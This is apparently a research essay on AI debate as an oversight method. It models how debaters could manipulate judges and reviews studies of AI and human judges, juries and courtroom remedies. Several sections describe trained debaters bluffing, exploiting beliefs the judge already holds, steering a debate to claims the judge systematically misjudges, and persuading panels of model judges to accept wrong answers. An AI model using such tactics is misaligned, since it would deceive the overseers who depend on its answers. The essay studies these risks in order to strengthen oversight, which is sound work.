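Suppose the judge in the log-odds model either upholds a charge or rejects it and fines the accuser. With the earlier values (*m* = 1.5, *d* = 0.8, *b* = 0.6, *c* = 0.2), an upheld charge gains the accuser 0.6 if it is false and 1.8 if it is true, because a true charge also undoes most of the trick. The table shows how often the judge must uphold a charge for the accuser to gain on average.

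| Fine for a rejected charge | A false charge pays if the judge upholds more than | A true charge pays if the judge upholds more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 11% |
| 0.6, the same as the penalty | 67% | 33% |
| 1.2, twice the penalty | 78% | 47% |

Under the Greek rule, the fine equals the penalty. If a judge upheld half of all charges, true and false alike, true charges would be profitable and false ones unprofitable. So a fine can help even if the judge is bad at telling true charges from false ones.

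This works only for tricks whose effect the judge can undo. If *d* is 0, an accuser earns the same from true and false charges, and a fine that discourages false charges also discourages true ones unless the judge upholds true ones more often. A false charge may also earn the accuser more than the value in the table, because it can lead the judge to discount honest evidence. Under Wells and colleagues' proposal, the proposer has to show that a critique is spurious, which is another accusation that the proposer gains by making whether or not it is true.

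Innocenti (2020), in *Halting retreats to metadialogues*, defends Krabbe's cost rule by arguing that people already enforce something like it. She analyses a 2014 blog post that tells readers to stop interrupting discussions of sexism by objecting that not all men behave badly. The writer penalizes the interruption with open contempt, and she would earn contempt herself if she were wrong. Innocenti argues that this risk gives readers a reason to believe the writer, who would be unlikely to take it unless she were confident. Similarly, an accusation that would seriously harm Bob's case if it failed is better evidence than one he can make without risk. But Innocenti concedes that even the winner of such a dispute loses something, because the original discussion has stalled. The post did not end the interruptions either.

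#### The last word, and who gets to accuse

Simultaneous final statements would remove the critic's advantage in speaking last. Elasky and colleagues used simultaneous speeches in every round, so neither debater could see the other's speech while preparing their own. This alone would not prevent false accusations, because each debater could still make one in the final statement, when the other could no longer answer it. The developer could also forbid new accusations in the final statements, but the rule would have to cover new arguments too, or debaters could save manipulative arguments for the end. Another system could enforce the rule fairly easily, since checking whether a claim is new is simpler than checking whether it is manipulative.

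A shorter debate leaves less room for a regress. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judges' performance, and that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. But their critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. When these critics were wrong, they had usually accepted a bad answer and seldom invented an objection to a good one. This supports Wells and colleagues' explanation that spurious critiques come from rewarding the critic for every rejection.

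A developer could therefore train only the proposer and leave the critic as it is. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested part of this idea on 28 questions in programming, logic and formal proof. It generated many critiques of each solution and compared ordinary critiques with the ones that most lowered the judge's opinion of the solution. Having a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but the more persuasive critiques brought no clear further gain. If that held in training, developers would have little reason to reward the critic for winning, and an unrewarded critic would not learn to accuse falsely.

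This may not hold during training. Arcadia Alignment chose among critiques that the model could already write, so its method can't show what a critic would learn over a long training run. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. A fixed critic may also miss new manipulation tactics.

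Some false accusations are honest mistakes, which better incentives would not prevent. To save money, Arcadia Alignment did not let its critics reason privately before speaking. The critics often named several flaws in a solution and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them. Letting debaters check accusations privately before making them would avoid this but take more computation.

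## Biases both sides can use and biases that favour one answer

Even if nobody makes a false accusation, the judge still has biases, and their effect depends on which debaters can use them. Both debaters can use a side-neutral bias, such as a weakness for confident speech, whichever answer they defend, so a zero-sum contest can cancel it. An answer-favouring bias, such as a mistaken belief the judge already holds, helps only the debater whose answer fits it, and nothing in the contest cancels it.

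### When both debaters use the same trick

Suppose Alice has the right answer and her evidence adds 1 to her log-odds, while a confident tone adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever debater uses it. The table shows how often she wins if neither debater exposes the other's manipulation.

| | Bob speaks plainly | Bob sounds confident |
|---|---|---|
| Alice speaks plainly | 73% | 38% |
| Alice sounds confident | 92% | 73% |

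Sounding confident helps each debater whatever the other does, so self-play should lead both to do it. Alice then wins exactly as often as if neither had. A consultant who sounds confident keeps the full advantage of 1.5 because there is no opponent to match it.

The training has still produced a system that bluffs. If the developer skips the debate after training and gives users only the opening answer, no opponent offsets its confident tone.

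An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large such effects are. They generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length, sometimes for the true accusation and sometimes for the false one. Some of the 369 judges read an original debate and the rest read a rewritten one. Judges of the rewritten debates chose the side with the trick 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Using the trick and speaking first each gave a side an advantage of about 0.35 in log-odds.

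This is much less than the 1.5 in the examples. It may still be too high, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none in the opposite direction. They also never gave both sides the same trick, so we don't know whether the effects would cancel.

Small tricks are hard to get rid of. In the earlier examples, Alice loses 0.2 by spending words on an accusation. If the judge imposes no penalty, exposing a trick worth 0.35 benefits her only if it undoes more than 57% of the trick's effect. If Alice uses the trick too, the judge can apply her warning to her own arguments.

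She could give up the trick before denouncing it. If both debaters keep using it, her log-odds stay at *e*, so giving it up helps her only if the penalty *b* exceeds (1 - *d*)*m* + *c*. A penalty that large would also have deterred Bob from using the trick.

Judges in the detective experiment rarely noticed the tricks on their own. When Liu and colleagues asked them afterwards, 30% of those who had read a rewritten debate correctly identified the side with the trick. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the trick may have protected them, but judges who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

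### When the effects don't cancel

A trick cancels out only if it helps both debaters equally. Self-play gives them equal skill, but they defend different answers, and some tricks suit some answers better. If Bob wants a drug withdrawn, he can describe a patient it killed. Alice can describe a patient who died for lack of it only if there was one. If emotional stories are worth 1.5 to Bob and 1 to Alice, the difference of 0.5 lowers her chance of winning from 73% to 62%. A bias that looks neutral in general can therefore favour one answer in a particular debate. The rules can also favour one answer, for instance if they let a critic write more than the proposer.

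Speaking order is another source of imbalance. Judges in the detective experiment were right 63% of the time when the side with the true accusation spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker almost as often when that speaker was wrong (59%) as when that speaker was right (63%). But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from two stories being easier than the others.

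In the simplified debate studied by Kovařík and Carey, the advantage goes the other way. A debater always does at least as well speaking second as speaking first, because it can respond to its opponent. Choosing the order at random does not guarantee a good answer. Suppose the question asks for a number between 0 and 1, and the judge would end at 0.4 if the debater arguing for a high number spoke first and at 0.7 if that debater spoke second. Kovařík and Carey prove that with a random order, any answer from 0.4 to 0.7 is then optimal to defend. If the truth is 0.5, the debate could settle on 0.7.

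### Tricks that balance still add noise

Two tricks that are equally effective on average may not cancel in a single debate, because Alice's confident tone may sway the judge slightly more or less than Bob's. The log-odds model assumes a fixed amount of randomness in verdicts, so accounting for this variation requires a slightly different model.

Suppose the judge estimates Alice's lead and votes for her whenever the estimate is above zero. The estimate varies from debate to debate along a bell curve centred on her true lead.

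| | Alice's lead | Standard deviation of the noise | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both debaters argue plainly | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Both use tricks that balance on average | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| The tricks also take up a third of each speech | 0.67 | 2 | 63% |

The noise doubles if each debater's tricks add independent variation with a standard deviation of about 1.2, because variances add (1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4) and the square root of 4 is 2. The last row assumes that Alice's lead shrinks in proportion to the words she no longer spends on reasons.

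More capable judges may be less noisy. In tests of AI judges, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a measure of their preference for padded answers fell from 0.547 for a very small model to about 0.13 for a much more capable one, which still showed some preference for padding.

Training can tolerate a lot of noise. Even in the last row, the right answer wins more often than the wrong one, so self-play still pushes the system towards it over many debates, but more slowly.

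### Beliefs the judge brings along

Now suppose that Alice's evidence adds 0.5 to her log-odds of winning, and that the judge starts with a belief that subtracts 1. Her log-odds are then 0.5 - 1 = -0.5, so she wins 38% of the time instead of the 62% she would win without the belief. Training then rewards the wrong answer more often than the right one, and running more debates does not help, because the belief favours Bob in every debate.

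Bob can exploit a judge's bias without doing anything that Alice could expose. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, give the example of a judge who correctly believes that masks protect against COVID-19, and who may therefore have trouble with the true claim that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. Bob could win by repeating accurate facts about how masks help. Alice has to overcome the judge's belief, and needs evidence worth another 0.5 just to draw level. She can argue that the general belief doesn't settle this claim, but that is an argument about masks rather than about Bob's conduct, and it works only if the judge is willing to reconsider.

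A starting belief is not always a bias. A judge with good reason to think a drug is safe should require more evidence from a debater who says it isn't. The belief does harm when it is wrong, or when it makes the judge discount evidence against it. If the judge gives that evidence half its proper weight, Alice needs evidence worth 2, instead of 1, to offset a belief worth 1.

AI judges can also favour one kind of answer. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70% of the judges' mistakes were accepting a wrong solution rather than rejecting a correct one. In one set of debates, the judge wrongly accepted a solution 18.5% of the time and wrongly rejected one 0.8% of the time. Such a judge favours whoever defends the proposed solution. But in the training experiment by Wells and colleagues, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions,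 so a developer can't assume that a judge's bias stays the same during training.

### Does debate correct mistaken beliefs?

Carro and colleagues tested this on 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. Each false statement fitted a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft will more readily accept that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, when in fact it banned the flights. About half the participants started with the true general belief and half with the false one.

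In the main condition, participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater wrote three speeches of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among participants who instead questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point rise probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group and did worse than guessing. Part of that low start was probably bad luck, and an unlucky group tends to do better the second time even if it learns nothing. The difference between the final scores, about 9 points, is a safer estimate.

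After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a different statement on the same topic, to see whether the correction carried over to it. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

Debate was less helpful to AI judges with mistaken beliefs. Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold the true general belief or the false one. Among judges with the false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after debate when it held the true belief, so debate strengthened whichever belief that model held. Even without instructed beliefs, debate lowered the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

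The instructions may explain some of this. The models had to answer from an assigned point of view, but also revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to its false belief may have been acting out its assigned role.

#### Strong beliefs

The beliefs in that experiment concerned unfamiliar subjects, so few people can have held them strongly. Rahman and colleagues studied a more contentious subject, COVID-19, with 34 people who held mainstream views and 34 sceptics. These participants judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and had access to reference sources. Judges could ask questions. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

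| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges most, because those in debate finished 15.2 points above those in consultancy. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. But debate improved both groups by 7 points. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better.

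The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, so a person's general view of the pandemic had little effect on which claims they got wrong. Judges' confidence in their first answer is a better test for a bias that favours one answer.

| Confidence in the first answer | Wrong answers that debate corrected | Right answers that judges gave up after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 61.5% | 11.8% |
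| 40% to 70% | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Above 70% | 33.3% | 13.1% |

Debate corrected most of the mistakes that judges were unsure about but only a third of their confident mistakes. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the confident mistakes, though the difference was not significant. It also led confident judges to give up right answers twice as often as debate did (26.7%). In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

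The two experiments are fairly good evidence that debate helps people with mistaken beliefs more often than it misleads those with correct ones. But neither team trained its debaters to win, and Carro and colleagues did not tell theirs what the judges believed. Self-play would teach debaters what judges tend to believe, because arguments that fit those beliefs win more often.

### How one error can decide a debate

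A judge who is usually right may still be easy to exploit if the judge's errors are systematic. This matters most in recursive debate, where the judge's ruling on a single small claim decides the outcome. Suppose Alice's case for the right answer rests on 100 small claims and the judge misjudges 2% of such claims. If the errors are random, the judge has only a 2% chance of misjudging whichever claim Bob disputes. If the judge always gets the same claims wrong, there is an 87% chance that at least one of Alice's 100 is among them, and a skilled Bob will steer the debate to it. Alice can't expose a false statement by Bob about that claim, because he hasn't made one. The judge already misunderstood it.

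In its 2025 post on systematic human errors, UK AISI proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to prove a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Before they start, Bob gets a rule for rejecting the judge's answers on at most a share ε of questions, and he can replace any answer he rejects with his own. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors on a share ε of questions.

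Alice would need more than one way to support each claim. If each of her 100 claims had two supporting arguments, and the judge misjudged 2% of those arguments independently, the chance that both would fail for at least one claim would be only 4%. Bob's rule is harder to withstand because he can aim his rejections at the arguments she needs. Two arguments that appeal to the same mistaken belief would also fail together.

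Listing every question that Bob would reject would take too long, so the proposal is to freeze a copy of Bob, nicknamed Cliff, and ask it about each question as it comes up. The developer tests Cliff on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

The hardest problem is choosing that sample of questions. A person may be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters might ask only strange questions from that 1%. The developer can see which questions trained debaters ask, but still has to assume that people are usually right about them.

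One reader commented below the post that Bob might be able to reject every question that matters to a dispute without exceeding his allowance, because those questions are a tiny share of all possible questions. Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to check some answers with larger teams of experts who have more time. Failing that, a developer could raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. This second method would set the allowance by what is practical rather than what is safe.

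### Several judges

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that varied juries might reduce the risk. The case for juries dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters decide independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows when each voter is right more than half the time, and less reliable when each is right less than half the time. The table shows this effect for the noisy judge, who is right 69% of the time, and the judge with the mistaken belief, who is right 38% of the time.

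| Independent judges | Majority is right, noisy judges | Majority is right, judges who share the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 38% |
| 3 | 77% | 32% |
| 9 | 89% | 22% |

A jury is a good remedy for noise, including the noise that balanced tricks add. It helps against an answer-favouring bias only if the jurors don't all share the bias. Suppose that jurors who hold a mistaken belief vote correctly 38% of the time, and jurors with no view vote correctly 62% of the time. A large jury will be right if fewer than half its members hold the belief. If the belief is worth 2 instead of 1, those who hold it vote correctly only 18% of the time, and the jury will be wrong once they make up about 28% of its members.

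Carro and colleagues tested juries by combining the votes of their human participants. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it when each vote counted equally, and from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the experiment, when confident judges' votes counted more. Most of the improvement came from the debate, since individual judges were already right about 61% of the time after reading one. Combining votes added perhaps 1 to 4 points.

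Weighting judges by confidence makes sense if confident judges are more often right. Here they were, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. But on questions where a mistaken belief is strong, the most confident judges could be the ones who are wrong. When people discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

Juries of AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did enlarging them from three members to seven. Requiring a panel of identical models to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and in panels of three identical models without a consensus rule, those who were right switched more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%).

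Panels of different models did better in discussion. Seven-member panels improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, and in those panels mistaken minorities gave in more often than correct ones. But Carro and colleagues also gave their members different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. They did not test voting by varied panels.

#### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong about 51. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected.

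A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation *r*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* - 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli's nine had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.2. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise the figure above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

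*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten AI judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. Human annotators did better on Kohli's measure, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though the comparison favours them because people also supplied the right answers.

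A varied jury helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. A developer has to measure this and can't infer it from the members' origins. A human jury might include people with opposing views on the subject. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges and sceptics were about equally accurate after a debate, so a jury that mixed them could do better than either group alone if the two groups tended to be wrong about different claims.

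Training puts a jury under more pressure than these tests did, because debaters will look for arguments that sway most of its members at once. Zhou found that a panel that accepted an answer only if three different model families agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong answers from a model trained to convince a judge. Zhou also found that having a judge commit to its own answer first blocked nearly all of them. A developer could draw a new jury from a large pool for every debate so that debaters could not learn the quirks of particular members, but they could still learn to exploit any mistaken belief that most of the pool shares.

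## Opposing lawyers and juries

Jury trials in the United States, England and other countries with adversarial courts are a long-running test of whether an opponent can expose manipulation. Two lawyers, each trying to win, argue before jurors who usually know little about the law or the subject of the case, and each lawyer gains by exposing the other's manipulation. The jurors, who decide the verdict, correspond to the judge in an AI debate. The trial judge, who runs the proceedings, has no counterpart in the basic version of debate.

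Courts seldom learn which verdicts were wrong, so real trials can't show how often exposing manipulation works. Most of the evidence comes from mock trials, in which researchers give people a transcript or recording of a case, change one detail for some of them, and compare the verdicts. These experiments usually include a group that never hears the improper evidence, so they can show whether a trick still helps the side that used it after it has been exposed. Most research on warnings can't show this.

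### What a lawyer can do

Before a trial, each side usually has to tell the other what evidence it will present, and either can ask the trial judge to exclude some of it. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The rule's official notes describe unfair prejudice as a tendency to make jurors decide on an improper basis, often an emotional one, which is close to what manipulation means in a debate.

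If improper or misleading material reaches the jurors anyway, the opposing lawyer has several tools.

| Tool | What happens | What the juror has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | A lawyer interrupts and names the rule that the other side has broken | Avoid guessing why the lawyer minds |
| Ruling | The trial judge accepts or rejects the objection | Accept the decision, often without hearing the reasons |
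| Instruction to disregard | The trial judge tells jurors to ignore something they have heard | Decide as if they had never heard it |
| Limiting instruction | The trial judge allows the evidence for one purpose only | For example, use an old conviction to decide whether a defendant is truthful, but not whether he is guilty |
| Cross-examination | A lawyer questions the other side's witness | Notice the weaknesses and discount the testimony by the right amount |
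| Opposing expert | A second expert disputes what the first one said | Decide who is right about a subject they don't know |
| Closing argument | Each lawyer sums up, and may question the other side's motives | Weigh the criticism against the evidence |

If the damage seems beyond repair, the trial judge can declare a mistrial, and a new jury hears the case from the beginning. Courts rarely do this because a second trial is expensive.

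### Telling jurors to ignore evidence

An early experiment suggested that objecting to a remark can increase its influence on a jury. *The University of Chicago Jury Project* (Broeder, 1959) describes how researchers played a recorded trial about a car accident to 30 juries of people on jury duty. Juries awarded an average of $33,000 when the defendant mentioned that he had no insurance, and $37,000 when he mentioned that he was insured and nobody objected. When his lawyer objected and the trial judge told jurors to disregard the remark, the average was $46,000.

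The objection and instruction therefore increased the effect of the insurance from $4,000 to $13,000, although they did stop jurors from discussing it. These numbers are shaky because only about ten juries heard each version, the recordings also differed in how clearly the driver was at fault, and Broeder gives no statistical test.

Later research found that instructions usually help a little. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect. Jurors tended to comply better when the trial judge explained the ruling. When the trial judge rejected the objection, the evidence had more influence than before, so a failed accusation can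 hurt the accuser's case as well as use up words.

According to *Calls for Speculation* (Reed, 2019), jurors told to disregard testimony typically rely on it less than jurors allowed to use it, but more than jurors who never heard it. The legal scholar David Sklansky accordingly argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that such instructions probably work, though imperfectly. The instruction helps the lawyer who objects, but the lawyer who introduced the evidence still gains from doing so. In the log-odds model, the repair *d* is above 0 and the penalty *b* is too small to deter lawyers from introducing such evidence.

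In *Coerced Confessions and the Jury* (1997), Kassin and Sukel had 85 students read an account of a murder trial. In some versions the defendant had confessed, under either high or low pressure from the police, and the trial judge either allowed the confession or excluded it. The students recognised that the high-pressure confession was less voluntary, remembered the ruling correctly and said that the confession had influenced them less. The confession still made them more likely to convict, even when they thought the police had coerced it, the trial judge had struck it from the record, and they said it had no influence on them. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described being unaware of an influence as one obstacle to correcting for it.

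#### Unable or unwilling

Jurors may also use excluded evidence on purpose, because they think it is true and want to reach the right verdict. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors learned that the trial judge had excluded a wiretap recording, either because the police had obtained it illegally or because it was unreliable. Those given the first reason convicted more often.

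This is a reason to expect exposure to work better in a debate than instructions do in court. Courts exclude much evidence that may well be true, because they want to protect people's rights or discourage police misconduct. Alice argues that Bob's tactic gives no good reason to believe his answer, and a judge who wants the right answer has no motive to ignore that.

Other experiments suggest that vivid material is harder to ignore. In two of them, mock jurors ignored ordinary inadmissible evidence, but unusual inadmissible evidence still made them more likely to convict. Bob's account of one patient's terrible death would presumably count as unusual.

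#### Does objecting draw attention?

In most of this research, jurors who heard the improper testimony also heard the objection, so the researchers could not tell which had affected them. Wilson, Spellman and York (2014) separated the two in *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* and found that objections made mock jurors rely more on incriminating testimony, while random interruptions made them rely on it less. They concluded that an objection shows jurors which testimony the lawyer is worried about.

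Reed's two experiments suggested that lawyers have less to fear from objecting than legal scholars suppose, but some courts share the scholars' concern. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, describe the case of John Poole, who was 18 when a Michigan court sentenced him to life without parole. He argued on appeal that his lawyer should have objected to a hearsay statement by his uncle that implicated him. The appeals court held that the lawyer was not incompetent for staying silent, because an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it.

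This risk is smaller for Alice because she can reply to the substance of Bob's point in the same speech as her accusation, whereas a lawyer who objects usually gets only a few words and must leave the rest for later. But if she criticizes only Bob's tone, the judge may conclude that she has no answer to his argument.

### Suspicion about why a lawyer raised something

*Can the Jury Disregard That Information?* (Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson, 1997) reports two experiments that offer the closest legal support for the idea that an opponent can expose manipulation. In the first, some mock jurors read a newspaper article in which the defence lawyer questioned the press's motives for printing incriminating information about the defendant. In the second, the defence lawyer objected to improper testimony and questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing it. Jurors who were given a reason to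 be suspicious convicted about as often as people who had never heard the incriminating information. Without such a reason, the information influenced verdicts despite the trial judge's instructions to disregard it.

In the second experiment the defence, which had a stake in the outcome, accused the prosecutor afterwards, much as Alice would. The accusation undid the trick's effect on the verdicts but left the prosecutor no worse off than without the trick, so the trick would still be worth trying in case the defence missed it. The defence also had two advantages that Alice lacks: the trial judge had excluded the testimony, which confirmed that the prosecutor had done something improper, and the prosecutor did not get to answer the charge.

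Sandberg and colleagues tried to build on this result. In their first experiment, 322 American adults read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. The prosecution improperly revealed an old conviction, and the trial judge told everyone to disregard it. For some participants, the defence lawyer's closing argument suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak. The suggestion alone had no significant effect.

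The researchers also tested three other remedies, alone and in every combination: a reason why old convictions are less relevant, an early promise to disregard improper evidence, and a request for advice to help future jurors do so. Only the combination of all four stood out, with a 60% chance of a not-guilty vote compared with 48% when no remedy was used. But the analysis tested 15 effects, so even if none of the remedies worked, at least one effect would more likely than not look significant.

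A second experiment with 624 people tested the full package.

| What participants read | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the old conviction | 43.5% |
| The conviction, with no objection | 44.7% |
| The conviction and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| The conviction, the instruction and all four remedies | 37.2% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. The package beat the instruction alone only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The old conviction barely affected verdicts, so the remedies had almost nothing to undo. The gap between the first and last rows is the most interesting result, because if it is real, the prosecutor lost votes by mentioning the conviction. But with about 160 people in each group, a six-point gap could easily be chance.

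The second experiment may understate what happens in a real trial, because participants spent an average of 8 minutes on it and did not discuss the case with one another. Still, it does not confirm the earlier finding, and the main evidence that suspicion restores a fair verdict is the two experiments from 1997.

#### When jurors already know the trick

Broeder's project also interviewed 225 jurors after 20 real trials. In six of the seven injury cases that the injured side won, the jurors based the damages partly on the sum that side's lawyer had asked for. They knew that such requests were inflated, and several believed that lawyers ask for about twice what they expect to get.

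In one case, a truck dealer on the jury proposed halving a $2,400 claim for the loss of a tractor on those grounds. Hours later, exhausted and still divided over the man's injuries, the jurors also halved the $37,500 his lawyer had mentioned. They had corrected for the tactic, but the lawyer's number still determined the award. A debater trained on such a jury would learn to offset the halving by asking for four times as much.

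But the same lawyer's mention of $75,000 angered some jurors and made them less willing to find the other side responsible at all. None of the defence lawyers in the cases Broeder describes had proposed a figure of their own, though he thought doing so should have made a difference.

### Cross-examination

Cross-examination lets a lawyer expose weaknesses by questioning the other side's witnesses, but it also lets the lawyer raise suspicions that have no basis. In *Dirty Tricks of Cross-Examination* (1990), Kassin and colleagues gave mock jurors a rape trial in which a lawyer asked a witness a damaging question without offering any evidence for what it implied. The question lowered an expert witness's credibility even if the expert denied the suggestion or the trial judge upheld an objection to the question. It did not lower the alleged victim's credibility.

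Cross-examination also helped jurors tell strong scientific evidence from weak in the mock trials described in *Individual versus group decision making* (2017). It did so when it revealed the flaws in the experts' weaker evidence, partly by making the jurors' discussion more productive. Some earlier experiments had found cross-examination ineffective, possibly because the participants had not discussed the case.

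Broeder's colleagues interviewed more than 1,500 jurors from 213 criminal trials and found that when the first ballot was divided, the majority side won about 90% of the time. An opponent's point may improve a jury's discussion, but to win, the opponent usually has to persuade most of the jurors before the discussion begins.

The effect of cross-examination may also depend on the subject of the trial. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making* (2024), a review, reports that in one mock rape trial cross-examination reversed the effect of expert testimony. Critics replied that the questioning went further than a real court would allow, and that research on other kinds of trial had not found this reversal. The first objection carries less weight for AI debate, where a debater can go that far unless the developer writes a rule against it.

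### Opposing experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court described cross-examination and contrary evidence as the traditional ways of attacking shaky expert testimony. To be a good safeguard, an opposing expert's criticism should damage a bad study more than a good one.

In 2008 the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors spot flawed research. Jurors read a written trial in which an expert testified for the defence, and the soundness of that expert's research methods varied between versions. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in some versions criticised those methods. The prosecution expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at spotting flaws. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution expert testified, regardless of whether the defence expert's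 research was sound or whether the prosecution expert had discussed it.

This is the problem of general suspicion again. The defence lost more when jurors stopped trusting experts because it was relying on its expert. An opponent in an AI debate could similarly hurt a debater whose case depends on difficult evidence just by making that kind of evidence look unreliable. Levett, in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, points out that people can learn to judge scientific quality better, so teaching jurors beforehand might work where an opponent's criticism did not.

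An experiment with 155 mock jurors seems more encouraging. A prosecution expert made invalid claims about hair found at the scene of a sexual assault. A defence expert who explained the limits of such evidence increased the number of not-guilty votes, while instructions from the trial judge had no effect. But because the hair testimony was invalid, jurors who trusted experts less in general would also have voted this way.

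An opponent who can explain what is wrong with a particular claim may counter it better than an authority, such as a trial judge, who gives general advice about it.

### Two advocates or one investigator

In many countries, including France and Germany, trials follow an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge leads the questioning and the lawyers do less. Comparing this with an adversarial procedure is one way to study what opposition adds, much as researchers compare debate with consultancy. The two comparisons differ because an inquisitorial judge is neutral, while a consultant is trying to win.

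In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on legal procedure, collected in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one, conducted with Allan Lind, some participants first read about similar cases that led them to expect guilt. This expectation affected their judgement less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. This is encouraging for AI debate because it suggests that a contest between advocates can weaken the effect of a belief the judge already holds.

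Another of their experiments found a drawback. Law students playing lawyers could pay to uncover facts about a case. Those who worked for one side searched hardest when the early facts went against their client, so the evidence that reached the decision maker looked more balanced than it was. A partisan can therefore make a weak case look stronger even by searching honestly.

Block and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, tested which procedure was better at revealing a fact that one party wanted to hide. The inquisitorial procedure did better when the other party had no idea what to look for, and the adversarial procedure did better when that party had a hint. Self-play should give Alice such a hint, because she runs on the same network as Bob and can guess what he might be hiding. She might not have one if Bob alone has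 read some of the documents.

#### Why advocates might do better in theory

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), the economist Hyun Song Shin compares an arbitrator who relies on two interested parties with one who investigates alone. In the model, the parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Shin finds that the adversarial procedure is more accurate even if the lone arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the arbitrator choosing which party has to prove its case.

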